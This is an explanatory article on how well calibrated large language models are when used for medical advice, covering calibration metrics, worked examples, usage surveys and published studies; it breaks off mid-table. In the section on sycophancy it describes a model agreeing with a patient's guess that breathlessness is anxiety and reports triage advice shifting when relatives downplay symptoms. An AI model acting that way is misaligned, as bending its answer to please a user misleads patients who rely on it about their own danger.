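# Poorly calibrated large language models in healthcare and the risk of patient deaths

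## What calibration means and how language models are used in care

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, is the best-known example. Doctors and patients now ask these systems medical questions every day, and the answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong. Someone who cannot check an answer has to judge from the answer itself how far to rely on it, which works only if the model is well calibrated. A model is well calibrated when the confidence of its answers matches the share of those answers that are right.

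Calibration is easiest to see in weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that day alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Checking the forecaster's calibration means counting how often it rained across all the days given a 70% chance. If it rained on about 70% of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. If it rained on only 50%, the forecaster is overconfident, because their stated confidence is higher than their actual accuracy. A forecaster whose stated confidence is lower than their accuracy is underconfident.

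Suppose a model assesses 100 people with chest pain and, for each of them, estimates a 90% probability that the heart is not the cause. If the model is well calibrated, the heart is the cause in about ten of them. If the heart is the cause in thirty, the model is overconfident, and anyone who relies on its figure will underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) define a system as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. They stress that this is a property of a whole population of answers. A single patient's death therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated. If one of the ten heart patients above goes home reassured and dies, the death is as compatible with an overconfident model as with a perfectly calibrated one, which would be wrong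 in ten of every hundred answers it gives with 90% confidence. Only the other ninety-nine cases can show which kind of model it was.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the confidence stated with them. A model that recommends antibiotic doses with 60% confidence each time and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but no hospital should use it because 40% of its doses would be wrong. A model that states 99% confidence and gets 90% right is more accurate but worse calibrated, because one dose in ten is wrong when its stated confidence implies one in a hundred.

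Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the score's absolute level. In a clinic where one headache in twenty has a serious cause, a model could assign 95% confidence to "nothing serious is wrong" for every headache patient. It would be calibrated but useless for finding the patient with a bleed in the brain, because everyone would get the same score. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it gave 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones, software with a cut-off at 97% could catch every error, but a patient who read "95%" would hardly suspect one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful in practice than calibration. That is debatable in medicine, as the headache example suggests, and a safe system probably needs both.

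Hallucination, the best-known fault of language models, is invented content, such as a dose for a child's seizure drug that appears in no reference book. Invented clinical facts and wrong doses remain a frequent failure in medical question answering, and people without training cannot easily spot them. Calibration instead concerns how sure an answer sounds. A model can invent a dose and add that the figure needs checking. It can also repeat a patient's symptoms correctly, cite a real guideline and invent nothing, yet still be confidently wrong about how ill the patient is.

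Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of the truth. Suppose a woman writes that her breathlessness is surely just anxiety, and the model agrees, though it would have raised the possibility of a clot in the lung if she had left out her own theory. Sycophancy can cause poor calibration in this way, because the user's opinion changes the model's confidence when the medical evidence has not changed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in written test cases. In borderline cases, but not clear-cut ones, the advice on how soon to seek care shifted more often when the case mentioned family or friends who made light of the symptoms. The paper calls this effect anchoring.

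### How confidence reaches the reader

The examples so far have used percentages, but most users never see one. Users see only the text of an answer, but the model also assigns a probability to each piece of that text, and an engineer can use these token probabilities to compute a figure for the whole answer. If asked, a model will also write a figure or a phrase such as "fairly sure", which researchers call verbalized confidence. The only other signal is the manner of the answer, which may hedge, refuse, or do neither. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse.

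A language model therefore conveys confidence through its tone. A firm instruction to rest and drink fluids implies near-certainty without giving a number, and so does an answer that omits the usual caveat. In one written case used by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a 36-year-old man with asthma is still wheezing after four uses of his rescue inhaler. The physicians who set the correct answers judged that he should go to the emergency department. One response from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, described his condition as "not clearly life-threatening right now". That phrase is a probability judgement in everyday words, and a frightened person would most likely read it as permission to wait. Adding caveats to every answer does not solve the problem, because readers then cannot tell which answers are doubtful.

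An answer can also be uncertain because the question leaves out information or because the model lacks knowledge. Someone who types "stomach ache since yesterday" has not given enough detail for any doctor or machine to be sure, and more training data would not help. A question about a rare drug interaction may have a definite answer that the model's training barely covered, in which case searching the literature would help a lot. A percentage alone does not show which reason applies.

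Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reported calibration. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

### Who uses these systems

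The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 72% had adopted at least one use of AI in their work. The headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. About 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. The survey asked about AI in general, so some of these tools may not be language models.

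Doctors also use language models for second opinions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine, and its safety test uses the same kind of question, in which a generalist writes to a specialist about a patient based only on the medical record. Some doctors put such questions to a general chatbot. Others use a clinical retrieval tool, which searches medical literature for relevant passages and then has a language model write an answer from them.

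OpenEvidence is the dominant tool of this type in the United States. The company told NBC News that about 650,000 American physicians use it, roughly two-thirds of the profession, and that they consulted it during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The core product is free to licensed clinicians, and advertising from drug and device makers pays for it. In December the company began offering it inside any US health system's electronic records without a licence fee, according to Pennic's *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (2026).

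A study published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 examined what clinicians ask OpenEvidence. It is not fully independent, since three of its authors work for OpenEvidence and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the platform. The French-language summary *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions (33.1%) concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis, whereas most published tests of medical models deal with diagnosis or exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, so doctors often consult the tool where they are least able to catch a confident mistake. The study did not measure whether the answers were right. An accompanying editorial warned that a reference at the end of a sentence does not guarantee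 that the model has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient in question. This is a problem for calibration because references make an answer look more certain.

Poor calibration is harder to notice in note-writing tools, often called AI scribes, which turn the conversation in the consulting room into a draft for the medical record. In the AMA survey, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Nobody asks these tools for a confidence estimate. If a draft omits an allergy or records the wrong dose, it looks as reliable as a correct one, and the next doctor may well act on it.

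In all these uses, the model's output reaches the patient only through a clinician, and developers rely heavily on that. Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, even though models cannot reliably indicate which outputs are uncertain.

### Advice with no clinician in between

Members of the public have no such reviewer. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they used chatbots for health. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Other independent polls found similar rates. A poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), which ended in early March, found that 32% had used AI for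 health advice in the past year. West Health (2026), working with Gallup in late 2025, put the share at one in four, or more than 66 million people.

Many of these people also see a doctor. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Many of the remaining questions surely needed no doctor, but 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or of an appointment. That second share was 38% among users under 30. For users who face these barriers, the chatbot's answer may be the only advice they get.

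The largest figures come from OpenAI and are worldwide. In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) stated that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT healthcare questions every day. By July, its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly figure at more than 300 million people. Both figures are the company's own counts. They cover ChatGPT in any form, not only ChatGPT Health, and include questions about everything from chest pain to building a healthier routine.

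OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a narrower product, on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, open at first to a small group from a waiting list. Users can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, so that the model can take their test results and medicines into account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and should support medical care without replacing it. On 23 July the company began opening it to all logged-in adult users in the United States, on free and paid plans. Because more than 70% of health conversations among people with early access had taken place outside the dedicated space, OpenAI also began allowing ChatGPT to use the connected records in any conversation if the user agrees. This should make answers more relevant, and it may also make them more persuasive, since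 advice that mentions a patient's own potassium level sounds as if it comes from someone who has read their records.

OpenAI's July announcement warns that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and urges people to verify important information. A month earlier, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's newer free model had become better at explaining uncertainty and at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the January version and found that about half of its responses to emergencies advised less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage). They do not think a disclaimer changes much, because people will bring emergencies to a free service that is open at all hours, and in practice it then sorts urgent cases from harmless ones, whatever its terms of use.

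Most wrong answers about health do no lasting damage, because the patient recovers anyway, a doctor or pharmacist notices the error in time, or the answer sounds doubtful enough that the person asks someone else. A mismatch between confidence and accuracy can endanger life because a person who gets a wrong answer in a confident tone has less reason to ask someone else, and people often use consumer chatbots without a doctor or pharmacist who could catch the error.

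## How calibration is measured and what an average hides

Measuring calibration requires knowing how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Many tests of medical models use multiple-choice exam questions, partly because they come with an answer key. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, but the result is an average, and a model can have an excellent average while being badly wrong about the few patients who are in danger.

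### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is a graph of accuracy against confidence. To draw one, a tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, for instance putting together all those between 80% and 90%. For each bin the tester works out the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then plots a single point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

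Suppose a model answers 200 questions about drug doses, with these results:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of answers | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

The lowest bin gives a point just above the diagonal, and the other three fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, where each bin counts in proportion to the number of answers in it:

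$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\right|$$

M is the number of bins, N is the total number of answers, and n is the number of answers in a bin. The bin's accuracy is acc, and its average confidence is conf. The last column of the table adds up to 8.5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.085.

That figure depends partly on where the tester draws the bins. Merging the two lowest rows into one bin lowers the ECE to 0.075, although no answer has changed, because the underconfidence in the first row cancels some of the overconfidence in the second. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence and a score read from their internal states had almost the same ECE with ten bins (0.033 and 0.034). With fifteen bins, the figures were 0.037 and 0.050, and stated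 confidence looked clearly better.

Chance also pushes ECE upwards. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so random gaps add to the total instead of cancelling out. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the result is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 50 answers whose true accuracy is 94%, the typical gap from chance alone is two to three points. A small test can therefore make a well-calibrated model look worse than it is.

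A further difficulty is that language models use so little of the confidence scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence figure from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, mathematics and popular misconceptions. Each model's three most common figures made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 more than two-thirds of the time and was right on 79% of those. Most bins are then empty or nearly so, and the ECE depends on two or three points of the diagram. The choice of scale also matters, since by the paper's measure, confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 carried more information about which answers were right than confidence on a scale of 0 to 100.

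### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score does without bins. For each answer it takes the difference between the stated confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then squares the difference and averages over all answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so one wrong answer at that confidence adds as much as 81 right ones. If every answer in the table has its row's average confidence, the model's Brier score is about 0.18. Giving every answer 50% confidence would result in a score of 0.25.

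The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability. ECE lacks this property. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain, a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score penalises this because it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. But a single Brier score does not show whether poor calibration or poor discrimination is at fault.

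AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than a coin toss. The model in the table reaches only about 0.62. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure would leave it unchanged, even if that greatly changed what a patient believed.

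### The same ECE with opposite dangers

Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 medical questions and get 800 right. One states 90% confidence in every answer and the other states 70%. Both are ten points off, so both have an ECE of 0.10. They also have the same Brier score, 0.17, and the same AUROC, 0.5.

The two models are very different for a patient. Someone relying on the 90% model expects 100 errors in 1,000 answers and gets 200, so half of the errors are unexpected. Someone relying on the 70% model expects 300 errors and gets 200. That person will check more answers than necessary, which takes time and money, and may dismiss a correct warning about a heart attack because the model sounded unsure. Underconfidence can also do harm, but it needs the opposite remedy from overconfidence.

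A signed average distinguishes the two models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose models, reports a "calibration gap", which is average confidence minus accuracy. This gap is +0.10 for the first model and −0.10 for the second. However, a model that is ten points overconfident on half its answers and ten points underconfident on the rest has a gap of zero even though it is poorly calibrated, so the gap should be used alongside ECE rather than in place of it.

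A model can have an ECE of 0.10 without ever being confidently wrong. The 70% model has an ECE of 0.10, and none of its 200 errors carries a confidence above 70%. A model that stated 90% confidence and was right every time would also have an ECE of 0.10. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), which compared six models on medical exam questions, therefore makes a common mistake when it says that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations "at a rate of at least one in ten decisions".

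If a model is overconfident in every bin, its error rate is at least as high as its expected calibration error (ECE), because confidence cannot exceed 100%. An ECE of 0.10 then means that at least one answer in ten is wrong, but not necessarily that the model was confident in those answers. A model that always states 50% confidence and is right 40% of the time also has an ECE of 0.10, and few people would call its mistakes confident. A low ECE doesn't rule out confident errors either, since a perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% confidence gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Measuring how often a model is confidently wrong requires choosing a confidence threshold and counting the wrong answers above it.

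### Perfect calibration that flags nothing

A model that states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right has an ECE of zero. Its confidence scores don't help find the 200 wrong answers, however, because every answer has the same score. A pharmacist with time to check 400 answers would have to pick them at random and would find about 80 of the errors.

A second model is also right 800 times, but it states 95% confidence on 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 57.5% on the other 400, of which 230 are right. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE alone can't distinguish the two models. If the pharmacist checks the 400 answers with lower confidence, they find 170 of the second model's 200 errors. The second model has an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.5 and 0.160 for the first.

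*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns of the equivalent in weather forecasting, the "climatological forecast", which gives every day the long-run average chance of rain. Language models can come close to this. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the models answered only 28% of 842 questions correctly. After recalibration, their stated confidence stayed near that average, which kept the ECE low, and in nine of ten test settings it never rose above 50%. A signal the paper calls behavioural consensus was less well calibrated, but sorted right answers from wrong ones about twice as well and had the best Brier score.

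*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that always states 99% confidence and is right 96% of the time has an ECE of just 0.03, even though it is equally confident in the 4% of answers that are wrong.

A hospital may care most about how many answers it can accept without review. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) examined this for questions about medical images, allowing an error rate of at most 20% among the accepted answers. On one set of questions about X-rays and scans, the confidence score with the lowest ECE (0.031) allowed 7.6% of answers across five models to be accepted. Two cruder scores based on token probabilities, which are not percentages and so have no ECE, allowed 11.5%. The share accepted depended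 on how few errors there were among the most confident answers, which ECE does not measure because it averages over all answers.

### A good average with failing emergencies

An average is most dangerous when it covers a mix of patients. Suppose a model gives triage advice to 1,000 people, each time with a stated confidence of 94%. Of these people, 950 have routine complaints, and the model is correct for 912 of them (96%). The other 50 have emergencies, and it is correct for 25 of them (50%). Its overall accuracy is 937 out of 1,000, or 93.7%, which is only 0.3 percentage points below its stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.003.

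Among the emergencies, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 44 points. The model is slightly underconfident about sore throats and very overconfident about heart attacks, but the average hides this because most cases are routine. Emergencies make up 5% of the cases but 25 of the 63 errors. To find the gap, the tester has to separate the emergencies and measure calibration within them. Adding more bins would not help, because every answer has the same confidence and so falls in the same bin.

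*Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources and no reliable internet, reports calibration separately by severity. The system's overall ECE was poor, at 0.275, and its calibration was worst for conditions in the critical category. The screen therefore makes percentages less prominent and shows possible diagnoses in ranked order with a severity label, since the system estimates order and severity more reliably than probability. Boie and colleagues found that calibration also varied between medical specialties, and they warn that pooled figures can hide safety risks.

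Splitting the results leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes each accuracy estimate less certain. With 25 right answers out of 50, the model's true accuracy on emergencies could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. That uncertainty is too small to explain a gap of 44 points, but it could explain a gap of five. To detect moderate overconfidence about emergencies, a test needs far more of them than a random sample of patients would supply.

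### Weighting errors by clinical severity

Accuracy also hides how serious errors are, because it counts a trivial error and a grave one equally. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the severity of errors that 21 models made on general, non-medical questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, but the number of DeepSeek's errors fell much more slowly as severity increased. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that give more weight to errors that could hurt someone.

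Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, developed a clinical uncertainty score, which is ECE with an extra factor w for severity:

$$\text{CUS} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

The weights run from 1.0 for routine questions to 3.0 for the most serious, and software assigns them by keyword. Words such as "sepsis" or "severe", drug names ending in "-pril", and phrases that suggest a question about diagnosis, such as "most likely", all get a 3.0. These rules are easy to reproduce but crude. Going by the published examples, a question about severe acne would get the top weight, while a plainly worded description of chest pain might not. Hossain and colleagues describe the categories as rough groupings, not clinical facts.

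For the triage model, weighting the score is no substitute for separating routine cases from emergencies. All 1,000 answers fall in one bin with a gap of 0.003, so even the maximum weight of 3 yields only 0.009. If the tester separates the two groups first, the average gap is 0.041 without weights and 0.085 with a weight of 1 for routine cases and 3 for emergencies.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether their score adds anything to ECE. They compared 686 combinations of model, method and risk category, mostly involving small, older models that choose among fixed answers. ECE alone accounted for 60% of the variation in the rate of harmful overconfident errors, and ECE together with the new score accounted for 79%. Part of this improvement is built in, because they counted an error as harmful if the model's confidence was high and the severity weight was at least 2.5. The same weights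 therefore helped to define both the score and the outcome it was supposed to predict. Randomly changing the weights by up to 25% made almost no difference to the link between the two, so the exact weights matter little within that range. This test does not establish whether the keywords identify the patients who are actually in danger.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a different measure, harm-weighted yield. It is the largest share of the work, with serious questions counting for more, that a hospital could accept while keeping the weighted error rate under a set limit:

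$$\frac{\text{total weight of the wrong answers accepted}}{\text{total weight of all answers accepted}} \le \tau$$

Here τ is the limit, and an answer's weight depends on how much harm a mistake on that type of question could do. The researchers compared equal weights with weights of 1, 2 and 4 and of 1, 3 and 9 for low, moderate and high harm. On the set of questions about X-rays and scans, the steepest weights cut the yield of their best score from 34.6% to 19.9%, because the models were right on 79% of low-harm questions and only 43% of high-harm ones. On another set, the yield rose slightly because the models did better on the high-harm questions. Models may therefore be weakest on either the least or the most important questions, depending on the set. These yields are upper limits, because the researchers chose and scored each cut-off on the same answers.

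The choice of weights can determine whether a model passes. If a hospital accepts all the triage model's answers, the plain error rate is 6.3%. Counting each emergency as four routine cases raises it to 12.0%, and counting each as nine raises it to 18.8%. With a limit of 15%, the model passes at a weight of four but fails at nine. Choosing between these weights requires a judgement, which cannot be derived from statistics, about how many minor mistakes are as bad as one missed emergency.

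So far, researchers have mostly made that judgement themselves. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had a language model draft their harm levels, then reviewed them without a clinical expert. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harm in the ratio 1:8:24, which they chose because it kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking does not show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a better method to rate severity. Clinicians rated the potential harm of each wrong recommendation on the World Health Organization's scale, which runs from none to death, and the researchers measured how far the raters agreed.

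Flores and colleagues would derive the weights from the decision being made, by asking how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. Calibration then matters most near the probability at which a clinician would change course. If nobody would act below 10%, a model that confuses 2% with 4% may do no damage, but one that confuses 8% with 12% changes what happens to the patient. The weights can also reflect patients' own views of which error is worse. Someone has to state openly how harmful each error is, which is probably an advantage.

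### Scoring free-text answers

All of these measures assume that each answer is either right or wrong and has one confidence figure, but patients rarely ask multiple-choice questions. A reply about chest pain may name a cause, suggest a test, recommend a drug and say when to call an ambulance, and a single confidence figure of 80% does not show which of these it applies to. Token probabilities are no easier to use, because a model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard grouping answers by meaning as a start, but consider the problem unsolved.

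Deciding which answers are correct is just as hard. The simplest method, comparing each answer with a list of accepted wordings, rejects many correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that exact matching marked 42% of correct answers to general questions as wrong. Such errors make a model look more overconfident than it is. When the researchers used the faulty marks to choose an adjustment to the models' confidence, the adjustment seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239. When people marked the answers, the adjustment made the score 0.103 worse. With the adjustment, a system that accepted only answers above 80% confidence would have rejected 57 more correct answers in every hundred, but only about eight more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

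Many studies now use a second language model to mark answers. It can mark "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged" as correct where the answer key says "heart", an example from Khanmohammadi and colleagues. Their model's marks agreed with those of one of the researchers, who was not a medical expert, on 96.5% of 200 free-text answers. *Calibrated?* (2026) had an intensive care clinician check 82 of its automatic marks and cautions against assuming similar agreement in other areas of medicine.

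Calibration is hardest to measure when answers are partly correct. The marking rules in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) count an incomplete answer as incorrect, which is sensible if the missing part is the instruction to go to hospital. Other markers are more lenient. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test on hospital records, three reviewers judged the same 100 answers and called 65, 46 and 39 of them correct. If the model had stated 60% confidence in every answer, it would be underconfident by five percentage points under the first reviewer's marks and overconfident by 21 under the third's. Most of the disagreement was about partial credit. If the answers each reviewer called partially correct are also counted as correct, the totals become 75, 68 and 68, and the same model would be underconfident under all three reviewers' marks.

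### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about the medicine or about what a good answer is. HealthBench is a large set of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's response met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referral. Differences in how harshly individual physicians judged explained very little of this disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and divided over the ones in between. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while true medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better-written test cases could therefore remove some of the disagreement, though the paper estimates that these gaps in information explain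 only about 3% of it.

More discussion does not always resolve disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated chatbot responses after a 90-minute session to align their standards, but they still disagreed too much for their combined ratings to be reliable. One expert gave the same low score to 92% of responses on a question about boundaries because of a settled view of what an AI must disclaim. Forcing the experts to agree would have hidden a real difference in clinical philosophy.

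When doctors disagree about the right answer, testers usually settle it by majority vote, which distorts calibration. Suppose that in each of 100 borderline cases, six of ten doctors would send the patient to the emergency department and four would not. A model that gives "emergency department" a 60% probability matches the doctors exactly. But the majority vote makes "emergency department" the right answer in all 100 cases, so the model is right every time and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. A model that gave the same answer with 100% certainty would have an ECE of zero. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) rejects the majority vote for this reason and compares a model's probabilities with the full spread of human opinions.

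The spread in the doctors' answers is still only opinion. Six doctors in ten choosing the emergency department does not mean the patient has a 60% chance of a serious illness, and all ten could be wrong. Where blood tests or the later course of the illness settle the diagnosis, a tester can score the model against what happened to the patient. An invented case has no such outcome, so the doctors' judgement is the only standard available.

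## How well medical language models know when they are wrong

Every measure in the previous section needs a confidence figure for each answer. Testers can ask the model how sure it is, read the token probabilities, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give widely different figures for the same answer. In medical tests so far, none has consistently separated right answers from wrong ones across models and types of question.

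### Three ways to get a confidence score

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask, and this is the only method that fits into an ordinary chat. A patient can type "how sure are you?" and the model will state its confidence in words or numbers, which is called verbalized confidence. Boie and colleagues had the model answer an exam question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked for a score from 0 to 100. But the model generates the score in the same way as any other text, so the score may reflect how people usually write about certainty more than how doubtful the answer is. The wording of the request may also matter. Boie and colleagues asked the model to "rate the uncertainty" of its answer on a scale where 100 meant certain, which a person could easily get backwards.

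Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter serves as the model's confidence. If the model gives "B" a probability of 70%, its confidence in B is 70%. The developer controls whether users can see these probabilities. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models in 2024 because their programming interfaces did not supply them. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could get them for GPT-4o but not for the newer GPT-5. A patient using a chat app cannot see them, but a hospital always can if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

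The third method relies on the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so if two diagnoses are almost equally probable, both will turn up over repeated runs. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, give the example of a model that chooses answer A in 12 of 20 runs, with an average verbalized confidence of 80%, and answer B in the other eight. The simplest score is the share of runs that agree, which is 60%. A second score also takes account of how the remaining answers scatter:

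$$1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p is the share of runs that chose each option and k is the number of options. With five options, the score is 0.58. A third score multiplies the share of agreeing runs by their average verbalized confidence, which gives 48%, so the same 20 replies produce three different confidence figures.

A hospital can measure agreement between repeated answers with any model, open or closed, because only the text of the answers is needed. It has to pay for ten or twenty answers to each question, and someone in an emergency department has to wait for them unless the runs happen at the same time. Patients could in principle open ten new chats and compare the replies, but few people with an urgent symptom such as chest pain will do this.

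Both of the last two methods can fail, and medicine makes the failures worse. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which is poisoning by drugs that block one of the body's nerve signals. The model writes this term in five pieces, or tokens. It gave the first, "Ant", a low probability, but once that was written it gave the others high probabilities, so the average over all five was 0.754. In a simpler, invented example, a first token at 20% followed by four at 99% averages 83%, although the model has only a 19% chance of writing the whole term. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this problem, but gives long answers low scores merely because they are long. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the design of these systems, which assign a probability to the next token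 and not to the diagnosis.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers has a different flaw as a measure of confidence. A patient who reports only a fever might have flu, a cold or pneumonia, so confidence in any one of them should be low. But as Ren and colleagues point out, a model trained mostly on common illnesses may answer "flu" every time. This perfect agreement reflects how often flu appears in the training text more than how likely this patient is to have it.

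### Verbalized confidence on exam questions

In an early study, language models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all since superseded, on 655 questions from medical licensing exams and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. According to the paper's summary, the gap for individual models ranged from 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but its detailed results show a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B and four models that were more confident when wrong. For three of those four, the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o averaged 64% on its right answers and 59% on its wrong ones, a difference too small for a doctor to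 use in deciding which answer to check.

The weaker models in that study were far too confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with an average confidence of about 76%. GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate models, was underconfident, at 63% confidence and 74% accuracy. Yet when Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave GPT-4o 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it averaged 91% confidence and got 78% right. Its accuracy hardly differed between the studies, but it was underconfident by 11 points in one and overconfident by 12 or 13 in the other. This is probably because Omar and colleagues had the models divide 100% among the four options, which pulls the top figure down, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for one figure about the chosen answer. The confidence a model states therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for it, which makes it risky to compare figures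 from different studies.

Boie and colleagues avoided that problem by giving six models the same request. Each model answered 2,000 questions, also from Indian entrance exams, with 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
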